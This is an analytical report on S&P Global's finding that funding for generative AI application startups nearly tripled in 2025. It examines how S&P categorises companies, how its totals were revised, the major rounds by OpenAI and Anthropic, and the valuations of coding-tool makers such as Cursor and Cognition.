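# S&amp;P's finding that generative AI application funding nearly tripled in 2025

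## What did S&P report in January 2026?

In January 2026, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that startups in generative AI applications raised more than $95 billion in 2025, the highest annual total in its records, across 143 funding rounds. Generative AI (GenAI) is AI that produces text, code, images, audio or video. It became a mass-market product after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. S&P's "application" category also includes the developers of the largest AI models, such as OpenAI, and those developers raised most of the $95 billion.

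S&P Global Market Intelligence, part of the financial-information group S&P Global, sells data and research about companies and markets. S&P Global manages it separately from S&P Global Ratings, which grades borrowers' creditworthiness. Market Intelligence's reporters publish GenAI funding figures every quarter. Iuri Struta wrote the instalments published in 2025, and James (2026) continued the series with *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026*.

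This report takes S&P's January 2026 findings from Winslow's article *S&P: Funding for GenAI Applications Nearly Tripled in 2025* in TV Tech, a trade magazine for the video industry. The article includes the main totals but not the quarterly figures behind them, so some of the detail has to come from S&P's earlier instalments.

### How a funding round works

A private company's shares are not listed on a stock exchange. When it needs money, it usually sells new shares directly to investors in what is called a funding round.

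An invented company has 8 million shares, all owned by its founders. Investors agree to put in $20 million at $10 a share. At that price, the existing shares are worth $80 million, which is the company's pre-money valuation. The company issues 2 million new shares to the investors, bringing the total to 10 million shares worth $100 million, the post-money valuation. The founders' stake falls from 100% to 80%, and the new investors own the other 20%.

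A firm that tracks funding would add $20 million to its total for the year. It would not count the $100 million valuation, which is the price of each new share multiplied by the total number of shares, not money that anyone paid. If keener investors had paid $20 a share for 1 million new shares, the company would still have raised $20 million, but its post-money valuation would have been $180 million and the investors would have owned only about 11%. So valuations can rise sharply in a year when funding stays flat, and the reverse can happen too.

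The same arithmetic works roughly on real deals, though large rounds, unlike the invented one, often include debt or money due later. Struta (2025) reported in the April instalment that OpenAI raised $40 billion at a post-money valuation of $300 billion in a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. That implies a pre-money valuation of $260 billion and a stake of about 13% for the new money, if all of it bought new shares. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation in September, which implies a stake of about 7%. In the October instalment, Struta (2025) counted 57 "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion) in the application category and put their combined value at $1 trillion. Companies in that category had raised $73.60 billion in the first nine months of the year.

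OpenAI and Anthropic both develop foundation models, large general-purpose AI models that serve as the base for many different products. Companies that develop the most capable ones are called frontier labs. They need money mostly for computing. Training a model (fitting it to enormous amounts of data) takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and so does inference, which is running the finished model for users. In the January 2025 instalment, Struta (2025) called these costs prohibitive and described most of the model developers as burning through cash. OpenAI planned to use its $40 billion round to expand its computing capacity. That round was more than 200 times as large as the $179.9 million raised in the same quarter by Synthesia, which makes AI video software and announced $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

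### The totals for 2025

According to Winslow, S&P attributed the record mainly to a few very large deals by frontier labs. It said so much capital was flowing in because those labs were competing with the "hyperscalers", the companies that run the biggest cloud data centres. S&P also thought the money had started a new cycle in venture capital (investment in young private companies) and had helped revive technology mergers and stock-market listings.

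The phrase "nearly tripled" appears in Winslow's headline. The article includes no 2024 figure to compare with the $95 billion, and S&P had published more than one figure for that year.

S&P ranked the fourth quarter of 2025 as the second-strongest on record for GenAI applications. Winslow names two deals as significant contributions to that quarter, a $15 billion round for Anthropic and a $40 billion round for OpenAI. But OpenAI's round closed on March 31, and Struta counted it in the first quarter. It is also too large to fit in the fourth quarter, since $73.60 billion of the year's $95 billion total had been raised by the end of September, leaving only about $21 billion for the last three months.

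The ranking still holds, because $21 billion would put the fourth quarter just ahead of the third, which had been second to the first at nearly $19 billion. S&P most likely put one of the year's biggest deals in the wrong sentence, though it may have assigned some of the money to a later date. The $21 billion is an estimate that assumes S&P didn't revise its figures for earlier quarters. S&P does make such revisions. S&P Global's *Global rounds of funding value jumps 34% in January, led by X.AI* (2026), a monthly count of deals in all industries, includes a warning that totals may not match those for earlier periods because of later disclosures.

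S&P also reported record funding for AI infrastructure, its category for companies that supply chips, cloud computing, data services and development tools. These companies raised $35 billion in 2025, up about 17% from $30 billion in 2024. Struta had put the category's funding at $27.47 billion by the end of September and expected it to pass the 2024 total by year-end.

Generative AI applications and infrastructure together raised about $130 billion in 2025, with applications taking nearly three-quarters. In 2024, applications took a little over half by any of S&P's figures for that year. Infrastructure's share therefore fell in 2025, even though its funding reached a record.

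The record for application funding lasted about two months. Reynolds and Struta (2026) reported in an early March 2026 podcast, *GenAI Foundation Model Funding Records and Data Center Power Debates*, that GenAI funding in January and February alone had exceeded the total for all of 2025.

### What one deal does to the average

The 143 rounds raised $95 billion, a mean of about $664 million. OpenAI's $40 billion round accounted for about 42% of the total. The other 142 rounds raised $55 billion, a mean of about $387 million. Without Anthropic's $15 billion and $13 billion rounds as well, the mean for the remaining 140 is about $193 million.

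Even that is probably far above what a typical company raised. The median (the middle round by size) would be a better guide, but Winslow doesn't report one. Cognition AI, which makes AI agents that write software, raised $400 million in the third quarter. Struta listed this as the quarter's largest deal in agentic AI, a fashionable part of the market where systems take actions for a user as well as producing content. It was still well below the "average" round for the year.

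The $664 million isn't comparable with the average that S&P published for 2024, which was $407 million, up from $133 million in 2023 and $33 million in 2022. The 2024 average also covers infrastructure companies, and S&P can't have reached it by simply dividing total funding by the number of rounds. Struta gave the 2024 total as just over $56 billion in 171 rounds, which works out at about $327 million a round.

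S&P may have left out rounds of undisclosed size. If about 138 of the 171 rounds had known amounts, the average would indeed be $407 million. The 143 rounds of 2025 may also include some of undisclosed size, in which case the average for rounds with known amounts is higher than $664 million. The trend towards fewer and larger rounds holds either way. S&P counted 273 GenAI rounds in 2023 and 171 in 2024, while total funding nearly doubled. Fierce Network's *Applications in focus as GenAI funding growth skyrockets* reports that S&P's analysts saw the same pattern in the first half of 2025.

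### The evidence for demand

S&P acknowledged worries about high valuations and circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. It still judged demand for GenAI robust. As evidence, Winslow cites the 46% of US adults who reported using a GenAI tool, a share that projections suggested could approach 100% over time.

The 46% almost certainly comes from S&P Global's *Adoption of generative AI tools is skyrocketing in the US* (2025), published two months earlier. S&P's research unit Kagan surveyed 2,500 US "internet adults" in September 2025, with a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. Winslow omits the word "internet". Adults who are not online presumably use GenAI less, so the share of all US adults would be somewhat lower.

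Kagan's earlier surveys had put the figure at 24% in March 2024 and 33% that September. Use rose nine points in those six months and thirteen in the next twelve, so it was spreading fast, though if anything the pace was easing. In June 2026 an article from S&P Global (2026) still put US use at just under half of internet adults, possibly based on the same interviews. PYMNTS's *AI Becomes a Daily Habit* (2026) put use of consumer AI tools at 54% of US adults in January 2026, up from 49% a month earlier, based on a sample of 3,497. Surveys that word their questions differently often disagree by this much, and both put the share of users at around half.

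Neither percentage is a good guide to revenue. Kagan counted anyone who reported using at least one tool, so an occasional user of a free chatbot counts the same as a paying subscriber. Nearly three-quarters of the users in its 2025 survey had used ChatGPT, or about a third of all the internet adults surveyed. That is impressive reach for a product less than three years old, but an investor would also want to know how many of those users paid.

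S&P also had evidence that businesses meant to spend more on AI but that many were struggling to make it work. In the third quarter of 2025, its technology research unit, 451 Research, found that AI ranked second among companies' spending priorities, behind information security. In the July instalment, Struta (2025) had reported that, in another 451 Research survey, the abandonment of AI projects had surged compared with 2024. Some of the causes were technical and others were cultural, such as employees not wanting to adopt new tools. Fierce Network also noted a mismatch between the money going into AI companies and businesses' satisfaction with the products.

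People at S&P interpreted these findings differently. In announcing a February 25 webinar, S&P Global called the outlook for 2026 "constructive" despite worries about a bubble. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026), published on February 27, was much less optimistic. It argued that complex financing had let the frontier labs keep growing "while obscuring true fiscal demand". It also classed user counts, such as the 46% figure, among the "shallow" indicators, which had not consistently led to profit margins or the power to raise prices.

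## What does S&P count as a generative AI application startup?

S&P sorts generative AI startups into two layers. In the January 2025 instalment, Struta defined the application layer as foundation model creators plus "vertical applications", which are products for a particular industry or task. The infrastructure layer consists of suppliers to the application layer.

| S&P's layer | Type of company | Examples |
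|---|---|---|
| Application | Foundation model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral |
| Application | Application makers | Synthesia (video), Anysphere (coding), Abridge (medical conversations) |
| Infrastructure | Chip designers | Cerebras, Groq |
| Infrastructure | AI cloud providers | Lambda, Together |
| Infrastructure | Data companies | Databricks, Scale AI |

How S&P classifies a single company can determine whether a category's funding rises or falls for the year. Scale AI, which labels the data that developers use to train their models, sold a minority stake to Meta for $14.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025. S&P counted the sale as infrastructure funding, and it made up more than half of the $27.47 billion raised in that category in the first nine months. Without it, infrastructure companies would have raised about $20 billion in 2025 instead of a record $35 billion, less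 than the $30 billion they raised in 2024.

Some AI funding falls outside both layers. In the October instalment, Struta put funding for the whole AI industry at $110.17 billion for the nine months, about $9 billion more than the two layers together. The difference presumably went to companies whose AI isn't generative, such as developers of self-driving cars. S&P's data file also lists agentic AI applications separately from GenAI applications, so it isn't clear which total includes Cognition, which makes coding agents.

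### Two meanings of "application"

Most readers would take "AI application" to mean something narrower, namely a product built on someone else's model. That would match ordinary computing, where an application is a program that does a job for its user, such as a word processor, and runs on an operating system that another company may have made.

S&P's own writers sometimes use the word that way. In the October instalment, Struta contrasted revenue growth at "the foundation model layer" with growth at "the application layer", after counting OpenAI and Anthropic as application startups. In their March 2026 podcast, Reynolds and Struta described applications as part of a story that "extends beyond foundation models".

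Still, the grouping has some logic. OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly to the public, and said in April 2025 that half a billion people used it every week. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a coding tool that competes with Anysphere's Cursor. An investor in OpenAI or Anthropic buys a share of both the models and the finished products, so anyone tracking funding has no obvious way to divide a round between the two.

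But the same reasoning could put OpenAI in the infrastructure layer. In the April instalment, Struta listed it among the few companies that own infrastructure, foundation models and applications. Readers who take S&P's $95 billion as funding for products built on existing models will overestimate that funding several times over.

In July 2026, S&P Global's *S&P webinar* (2026) still used the category "GenAI application companies" and noted that most of their funding had gone to top-tier foundation model developers.

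### How much went to application makers

In the October instalment, Struta separated the foundation model developers from the other companies in the application layer. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and the developers' totals and the shares are calculated from them.

| Period | Application makers | Foundation model developers | Whole layer | Application makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
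| 2024 | 7.70 | 29.53 | 37.23 | 21% |
| January–September 2025 | 8.77 | 64.83 | 73.60 | 12% |

Application makers raised more in nine months of 2025 than in all of 2024, but their share of the layer's funding fell by almost half. The layer's total funding rose by $36.37 billion from 2024, and foundation model developers accounted for $35.30 billion, or 97%, of the increase.

Comparing nine months with twelve slightly understates the growth in application makers' funding. Their monthly average rose by about half, from $640 million to $970 million, while the model developers' average almost tripled, from about $2.5 billion to $7.2 billion.

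The fall in share also depends heavily on OpenAI's $40 billion round. Without it, application makers would have had 26% of the nine-month total. That isn't a fair comparison with the 21% of 2024, since it removes the largest deal from only one of the two years, but it does suggest that application makers weren't losing their investors.

Application makers' funding had grown faster in 2024 than in 2025, rising to two and a half times the $3.06 billion they raised in 2023. The January 2025 instalment put funding for the whole layer at $22 billion in 2023, which would make the application makers' share about 14%. That percentage is rough because S&P later revised its 2024 total and may have revised the 2023 total too.

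Winslow reports S&P's full-year total for 2025 without splitting it between application makers and model developers, but fourth-quarter figures set limits on each group's share. Anthropic's $15 billion round took most of the estimated $21.4 billion that the layer raised that quarter, leaving about $6.4 billion for all other companies, including $2.3 billion that Anysphere raised in November. Application makers therefore raised between $11 billion and $15 billion in 2025, or 12% to 16% of the layer's total. Even 16% would be below their 21% share in 2024, and model developers would still account for nearly nine-tenths of the year's increase.

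Figures from CB Insights, another tracker, can't narrow the range, because the two firms must have counted the big labs' deals differently. CB Insights' *AI of the tiger* (2026) lists 2025 funding for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that adds up to $86.3 billion. Subtracting this from S&P's $95 billion leaves less than $9 billion for every other company in the layer, but application makers alone had raised that much by September.

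S&P's figures for application makers have also changed. In the July instalment, Struta reported that they had raised $2.4 billion in the second quarter, a record at the time. The October figures imply that they raised more than $3.3 billion that quarter. Application makers raised $2.72 billion in the third quarter, which left $6.05 billion for the first half. Only the second quarter was higher than the third, so less than $2.72 billion of the first-half total came from the first quarter. Late disclosures or a change in which companies S&P included could explain the difference.

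The group's boundary is loose. The July instalment discussed Perplexity, an AI search company, among the businesses that had started out on other companies' models, but S&P Global's February 2026 retrospective gave it as an example of a "foundation lab".

### What application makers do, and what it costs them

Coding tools are the best-funded example. One is Cursor, a program for writing software in which a model suggests, writes and corrects code. In October 2025, Struta said coding was one of the main uses where businesses were seeing results, and that the makers of these tools typically relied on other companies' foundation models.

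The rest of the group is varied. Abridge sells medical professionals conversational tools that can turn a doctor's talk with a patient into notes for the medical record. Perplexity answers search queries. Synthesia and Runway generate video, Grammarly corrects prose and is expanding into office software, and Instabase automates business processes. Struta named Abridge, Grammarly and Runway as the companies that raised large rounds in the second quarter of 2025. According to New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the generative AI market?*, Abridge raised money twice that year.

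All of these businesses can rent a frontier model instead of training one before they start selling. They pay the developer for each request, so they incur most of their computing costs only once they have customers. Fierce Network quoted Struta in July 2025 as saying that many application makers had strong businesses that were "not capital-intensive" and so didn't need multibillion-dollar rounds. He gave the rival coding tools Cursor and Windsurf as examples.

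An application maker that rents a model can lose money on heavy users. If a customer pays $20 a month for a coding tool and the tool's maker pays a model developer $8 for that customer's requests, the maker keeps $12, a gross margin of 60%. If a heavier user on the same plan sends requests that cost $30, the maker loses $10 a month on that user. A maker with many heavy users can therefore lose more money as it becomes more popular. Makers of ordinary software rarely have this problem because supplying one more user costs them very little.

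### Anysphere and Cognition

Anysphere's valuation grew more than tenfold during 2025, from $2.6 billion to $29.3 billion, according to S&P Global. The Decoder reported that the company raised over $900 million in June, and Sacra puts its valuation in that round at $9.9 billion. Cursor (2025) announced another $2.3 billion in funding in November. Four months earlier, Struta had used the company as an example of one that didn't need rounds of that size.

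Those two rounds came to more than $3.2 billion, or 20% to 30% of what all application makers raised in 2025, if the range estimated above is right. So funding was concentrated among the application makers too, though less than in the layer as a whole.

Anysphere's revenue also grew quickly. Struta's July instalment put its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) at $300 million, and Nolan (2025) reported that annualised revenue reached $1 billion in November. The November investors therefore paid about 29 times revenue.

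Cognition's investors have paid much more. The company makes Devin, an agent that carries out programming tasks with little supervision. Its $400 million round in 2025 valued it at $10.2 billion, and it has raised money three more times since (Rojas, 2026, *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion*). The revenue figures in the table come from Cognition's own announcements, *Do it all with Devin* (2026) for May and September and Cognition (2026) for December.

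| Round | Raised | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anysphere, November 2025 | $2.3 billion | $29.3 billion | $1 billion | about 29 |
| Cognition, May 2026 | $1 billion | $26 billion | $492 million | about 53 |
| Cognition, September 2026 | over $2 billion | $48 billion | almost $900 million | about 53 |
| Cognition, December 2026 | over $3 billion | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion | about 56 |

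Cognition's valuation tripled in about seven months, but its revenue nearly tripled too, so investors were paying roughly the same price for each dollar of sales in December as in May. Whether they should pay over 50 times revenue depends largely on how long customers stay. Advika Jalan, head of research at the venture capital firm MMC Ventures, told Struta that some startups' recurring-revenue figures were correct but that "churn can be extremely high". Churn is the rate at which customers cancel, and run-rate revenue is calculated as if none will.

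These rounds are hard to reconcile with the idea that application makers need little capital. Cognition raised over $6 billion in 2026, more than two-thirds of what all application makers had raised in the first nine months of 2025. When reports of the December round first appeared, the technology critic Ed Zitron asked why the company needed $5 billion. *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn* (Dina, 2026) opens with his question.

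Cognition's announcement lists two priorities, agents that work as a team and software security, but doesn't give a cost for either. Some of the funding may go toward model development, since Cognition no longer relies only on other companies' ready-made models. 凤凰网's *再融200亿！全球最贵AI编程独角兽诞生，三华人创业，超越Cursor* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports that Cognition has released several models based on Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Adapting an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch, but it still requires chips and researchers.

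### Are application makers just "wrappers"?

Critics call companies like these "AI wrappers", meaning that they put a thin layer of software around someone else's model. If most of a product's value comes from the model, the application maker has little protection if the model's developer raises its prices, cuts off access or sells a similar product.

Struta answered this objection in the July 2025 instalment. Several wrappers had done very well, some by serving niches that interested larger competitors less. They had also benefited from not being tied to one developer, because they could send easy requests to one model and hard ones to another. Some were building their own models by modifying open-source ones. In February 2026 S&P Global went further, arguing that general-purpose models were becoming interchangeable, while specialised products had "narrower but defensible moats". It cited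 Anysphere's valuation as evidence.

Anysphere's experience over the following months supports the critics on several points. 鲍's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a June 2026 account on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes a company with persistently negative gross margins that depended on Anthropic, a supplier that was becoming a rival. One employee said Cursor's requests had once brought in 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Before launching Claude Code, Anthropic's executives privately assured Cursor's managers that it was more of a research project than a major product. By February 2026, Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor, and developers were announcing on social media that they had switched.

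Cursor's managers also had reason to worry about losing access, because Anthropic had earlier cut off Windsurf's access to its models while Windsurf was in talks to sell itself. Being able to switch models offers some protection, but less when customers want one particular model.

In January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told an urgent staff meeting that the company had to build its own models. Cursor had released its first, Composer, the previous autumn. Later versions started from Moonshot's open Kimi model, and Cursor said that more than 85% of the work in the May 2026 version was its own. 鲍 reports that Composer was popular for its speed and low price. Building its own models was the third strategy Struta had described, and Composer seems to have succeeded as a product.

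In April 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had already bought the frontier lab xAI, secured the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reported in June that SpaceX would go ahead with the purchase and pay in shares. The deal closed in August. *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* (Sunil, 2026) reported that Cursor said SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models that were cheaper to run.

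The wrapper objection was right about the risks to Cursor but wrong about its valuation. A supplier became Cursor's main competitor, and Cursor needed far more computing power than it could comfortably buy. But investors who bought in at a valuation of $29.3 billion in November 2025 had a claim on shares worth about twice as much nine months later. Sales also kept growing. Sacra's *Cursor* estimates annualised revenue of $4 billion in May 2026, though 鲍 gives the reported figure as $2.7 billion.

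S&P's argument about niches is harder to apply to coding, which became one of the businesses the frontier labs wanted most. In July 2026 James attributed Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI to its focus on business uses such as coding. The argument may suit medical software better. Struta found no clear winners in healthcare AI, where investors had put more than $6.7 billion into 254 deals since 2023, an average of about $26 million each. Hospitals were also keener to try AI on administrative work than on treating patients, which favours products like Abridge's. But large competitors may still enter small markets they have ignored so far. James reported that funding outside foundation models was stable, but that investors were growing cautious as the dominant developers released competing products in one industry after another.

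## Did funding nearly triple?

The claim that funding nearly tripled is roughly right. S&P's total for 2025 is between 2.6 and 3.2 times its total for 2024, depending on which of its 2024 figures is used. In January 2025, Struta (2025) put application funding for 2024 at "over $30 billion". By October, Struta was giving $37.23 billion for the same year.

| What is compared | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
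|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, using the January 2025 figure for 2024 | over $30 billion | over $95 billion | up to about 3.2 |
| Applications, using the October 2025 figure for 2024 | $37.23 billion | over $95 billion | about 2.6 |
| Applications and infrastructure, using the October 2025 figures for 2024 | $67.54 billion | about $130 billion | about 1.9 |

Infrastructure funding grew by only about 17%, so funding for generative AI as a whole nearly doubled rather than nearly tripled.

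"Nearly tripled" doesn't quite match either ratio for applications. It would fit a 2024 total of about $33 billion, a figure S&P may have had in mid-2025. In July, Struta gave $58.7 billion for all GenAI funding in 2024. If infrastructure still accounted for the "almost $26 billion" reported in the January instalment, applications had just under $33 billion, and $95 billion is 2.9 times that. This is a guess, and the phrase may instead be TV Tech's own generous rounding of 2.6.

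"Nearly tripled" best describes funding for foundation model developers. If application makers raised between $11 billion and $15 billion in 2025, as estimated above, the developers raised $80 billion to $84 billion, or 2.7 to 2.8 times the $29.53 billion they raised in 2024. Application makers' funding also grew rapidly, but only to between 1.4 and 1.9 times its 2024 level.

The increase was also large enough to account for nearly all the growth in private funding across all industries. S&P Global (2026) reported that funding rounds in all industries rose 17.61% in 2025 to $392.53 billion, an increase of about $59 billion. Funding for GenAI applications grew by about $58 billion. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that all other companies combined, from biotechnology to AI chips, raised about $297 billion in both years. The match is partly luck because S&P's two datasets don't include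 exactly the same deals, but there was still little sign of a funding boom outside GenAI applications.

### Why the total for a past year keeps changing

In January 2025, S&P put total GenAI funding for 2024 at just over $56 billion. In July, it put the total at $58.7 billion, and its October figures for the two layers add up to $67.54 billion. The 2024 total therefore grew by about a fifth from January to October, mostly after July.

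Some of the increase came from late reporting. Private companies often announce a round weeks or months after it closes, and data firms find others later still. S&P's monthly counts of rounds in all industries, which carry a warning about such revisions, give an idea of the scale. S&P Global's *Value of VC funding rounds down in October* (2025) reported $31.11 billion in 1,007 rounds for October. A month later, S&P Global's *Value of November VC rounds of funding down month over month* (2025) put the October total at $36.19 billion in 1,242 rounds.

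In the original count, the value of the month's rounds was up nearly 3% from October 2024, and their number was down 36%. In the revised count, compared with the same 2024 figures, the value was up about 20% and the number was down 21%.

The additions are larger over a year. In May 2025, Siccion and Gupta (2025) reported $129.53 billion for January to April, again for all industries. S&P Global's *Global private equity, venture capital rounds of funding down in April* (2026) reported $300.01 billion for the same months of 2026, up 93.2% from a year earlier. That increase implies a total of about $155 billion for January to April 2025, a fifth more than the first count.

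Rounds reported late probably can't explain the whole increase in the 2024 GenAI total, though. S&P added almost $9 billion to it between July and October 2025, more than six months after 2024 ended, and rounds worth billions rarely stay secret that long. It seems more likely that S&P changed the list of companies it counts or moved some of them between categories.

Moving a large deal between categories can change measured growth even when total investment stays the same. If S&P had counted Meta's $14.8 billion stake in Scale AI under applications instead of infrastructure, the 2025 application total would have been about $110 billion, or 2.9 times the 2024 total instead of 2.6 times.

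S&P may have treated the Scale AI deal differently at different times. Fierce Network reported from an S&P webinar in July 2025 that GenAI companies had raised nearly $80 billion in the first half, with applications getting four times as much as infrastructure. That implies about $16 billion for infrastructure. Counting Scale AI's $14.8 billion as infrastructure would bring that category to about $19 billion, since infrastructure companies had already raised roughly $4 billion in the first quarter. However, the ratio may have been approximate, and Struta's article that month gave a different total for the half-year, approximately $70 billion.

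### A $40 billion round that shrank and came back

A deal can also change size after S&P has counted it. Investors may join late. For example, S&P Global recorded a $20 billion round for xAI in January 2026 and noted that Tesla was due to invest another $2 billion. A company may also announce a large sum and collect it in instalments, so a data firm has to choose whether to count the amount promised or the amount paid.

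S&P seems to have treated OpenAI's $40 billion round both ways in its monthly data. Anjum and Gupta (2025) counted it in full in March 2025. In August, Siccion and Gupta reported $217.03 billion for the first seven months of the year, including $23.66 billion in July, which leaves about $193 billion for the first half. The totals in S&P Global's *Anthropic round lifts August venture capital funding to 5-month high* (2025), published a month later, leave only about $162 billion for the same six months.

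Revisions usually raise the total, but this one lowered it by $31 billion. S&P had probably cut OpenAI's $40 billion round to about $9 billion, roughly what OpenAI had received by then. That would also explain why the same September article described Anthropic's $13 billion round as the largest of the year so far.

Between September and early November, S&P's total for January to August rose by about $40 billion, enough to restore OpenAI's full round and add some ordinary late disclosures. S&P didn't explain either change in these articles, so this explanation is inferred from the totals.

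The GenAI series, the source of the $95 billion figure, still included the full $40 billion in late October. If it had included only $9 billion of that, the 2025 total would have been about $64 billion, or 1.7 times the revised 2024 total. This choice affects the growth figure more than any other single choice.

### Is $95 billion still S&P's figure for 2025?

The 2.6 in the table is probably slightly too low, because S&P had less time to count deals for 2025 than for 2024. It published the $95 billion total for 2025 in January 2026, only a few weeks after the year ended, whereas the $37.23 billion total for 2024 includes nine months of additions. Comparing the first totals published for each year gives about 3.2, but both of those totals are incomplete.

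The best comparison would use a later figure for 2025, and S&P has hinted at one. In July 2026, James wrote that the $217.7 billion raised by GenAI application companies in the first half of 2026 was "effectively doubling the entire total for 2025". Four days later, S&P Global reported that Struta had made the same claim in a webinar. That would put the 2025 total at about $109 billion, not $95 billion.

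A revised 2025 total seems likelier than rounding in both articles. $217.7 billion is almost 2.3 times $95 billion, and a writer with those two numbers would more naturally have written "more than double", which is also the stronger claim. The revision would have raised the 2025 total by about 15% in six months, which is unremarkable compared with the additions to 2024. Moving Scale AI into the application layer would have had almost the same effect, though neither article contains specific evidence of that.

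If the 2025 total is now about $109 billion, it is 2.9 times the 2024 total of $37.23 billion, so "nearly tripled" is a good description. The ratio would be lower if S&P has also raised its 2024 figure since October 2025.

### The number of rounds

The 143 rounds in 2025 cover only applications, while Struta's earlier counts, 273 in 2023 and 171 in 2024, cover all GenAI companies, including infrastructure. The figures therefore don't show a further decline in 2025.

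Just 29 infrastructure rounds would have brought the combined count for 2025 above the previous year's 171. Three of the five largest GenAI rounds in the third quarter went to infrastructure companies. These were Databricks, Nscale and Cerebras, which supply data software, cloud computing and chips.

The evidence for the start of the year is better. Struta counted 36 rounds across both layers in the first quarter of 2025, against an average of about 43 a quarter in 2024. At that pace, GenAI as a whole would have had 144 rounds in 2025, but applications alone had 143. Either dealmaking picked up after March or S&P later found more first-quarter rounds, and probably both.

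A proper comparison for the 143 deals came in 2026, when James reported 18 application deals in the second quarter, against a quarterly average of about 36 in 2025. The count of 18 may still rise, because small rounds are the most likely to be recorded late.

### The fourth quarter

The estimate of about $21 billion for the fourth quarter suggests that Winslow's sentence is wrong to place OpenAI's $40 billion round there. This is an inference from published totals, but S&P's monthly data supports it. Across all industries, S&P Global counted $36.19 billion in October, $25.22 billion in November and $33.99 billion in December, so a $40 billion round would exceed the total for any of those months. The accounting firm KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2025* (2025) also places the round in the first quarter and attributes that quarter's unusually high total to it.

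S&P might still have moved part of the round to the fourth quarter, for example to match a later payment, but its own ranking limits how much. Applications raised roughly $44 billion in the first quarter, counting OpenAI's $40 billion and about half of the nearly $8 billion that all other GenAI companies raised. Every $1 billion moved narrows the gap between that $44 billion and the fourth quarter's $21 billion by $2 billion, so moving a little over $11 billion would have made the fourth quarter the strongest on record. S&P called it the second-strongest, so at least $28 billion or so of OpenAI's round must have stayed in the first quarter.

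Anthropic's $15 billion round, the other deal in Winslow's sentence, does fit, but S&P's monthly articles for October and November don't list it among the largest deals. The largest they list are a $2 billion round for the AI developer Reflection AI in October and a $1.5 billion round for the cloud provider Lambda in November. The November list also omits the $2.3 billion round that Anysphere had announced. S&P may have dated Anthropic's deal to December or left it out of the monthly series, which covers only rounds backed by private equity and venture capital firms.

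## Who raised the money, and when did it arrive?

OpenAI and Anthropic together raised about three-quarters of the $95 billion that S&P counted for 2025. OpenAI received more than half of its money on December 26, almost nine months after it announced the round. Part of Anthropic's money did not arrive until 2026.

The table lists the year's largest rounds by foundation model developers, with post-money valuations. It excludes Anysphere's $2.3 billion round in November, which was bigger than some of these, because Anysphere makes applications.

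| Company | Date in 2025 | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 3 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
| OpenAI | March 31 | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| Safe Superintelligence | April | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks |
| xAI | July | $10 billion, including debt | — | — |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July | $2 billion | $12 billion | Andreessen Horowitz |
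| Anthropic | September 2 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ |
| Mistral | September | €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) | €11.7 billion | ASML |
| Reflection AI | October | $2 billion | $8 billion | Nvidia |
| Anthropic | November 18 | up to $15 billion | — | Nvidia and Microsoft |

OpenAI announced its $40 billion round in a blog post, *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), which says the money was for research, computing and products but gives no payment dates. Fortune (2025) reported that the round was the largest in PitchBook's data and almost doubled OpenAI's valuation from $157 billion the previous October. The previous record for a private technology company was the $14 billion that the Chinese payments firm Ant Group raised in 2018, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Valued at $300 Billion After Record-Setting Funding Round*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $40B in funding, increasing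 its post-money valuation to $300B* (2025) lists Microsoft and the investment firms Coatue, Thrive Capital and Altimeter among those that joined SoftBank.

Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a $61.5 billion valuation in March, after reportedly seeking only $2 billion at first (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research*, 2025). In a September round, investors valued the company at three times as much. Anthropic said in announcing that round that its run-rate revenue had passed $5 billion, up from about $1 billion at the start of the year.

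Three of the companies in the table were new labs with little or nothing to sell. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, formerly its chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Two former Google DeepMind researchers started Reflection AI. Their investors were paying mainly for the people. These labs raised a hundred times the $20 million that Advika Jalan of MMC Ventures described to Struta as the least a startup would raise when "there isn't even a product, there is just a team".

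OpenAI raised 42% of S&P's total for the year, and Anthropic's three rounds made up another 33%, counting the November deal in full. The other 139 rounds raised the remaining $23.5 billion. CB Insights found that developers of large language models took 41% of all AI funding in 2025. Its figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI add up to $86.3 billion.

The number of companies raising large sums grew much less than the sums did. Szkutak (2025) counted 49 US AI startups that had raised at least $100 million in 2024, and the same number for 2025 by late November. Many more of the 2025 companies had done so more than once. S&P Global (2026) described a split market, in which a select group of labs raised the very large rounds and early-stage money went to specialists.

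### When OpenAI received its $40 billion

In a large private investment, the two sides usually sign an agreement on the amount and price before the closing, when the investor pays and receives its shares. The closing can come months after the signing, but in news about startups, "closed" often means only that the parties have signed.

OpenAI's round is an example. Struta wrote that it closed on March 31, but SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) shows that the two companies signed an agreement that day and scheduled two closings for later in the year. SoftBank would invest $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December, both at a pre-money valuation of $260 billion. It planned to pass on up to $10 billion to other investors, so its own share would be up to $30 billion. The size of the December payment also depended on a corporate restructuring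 at OpenAI.

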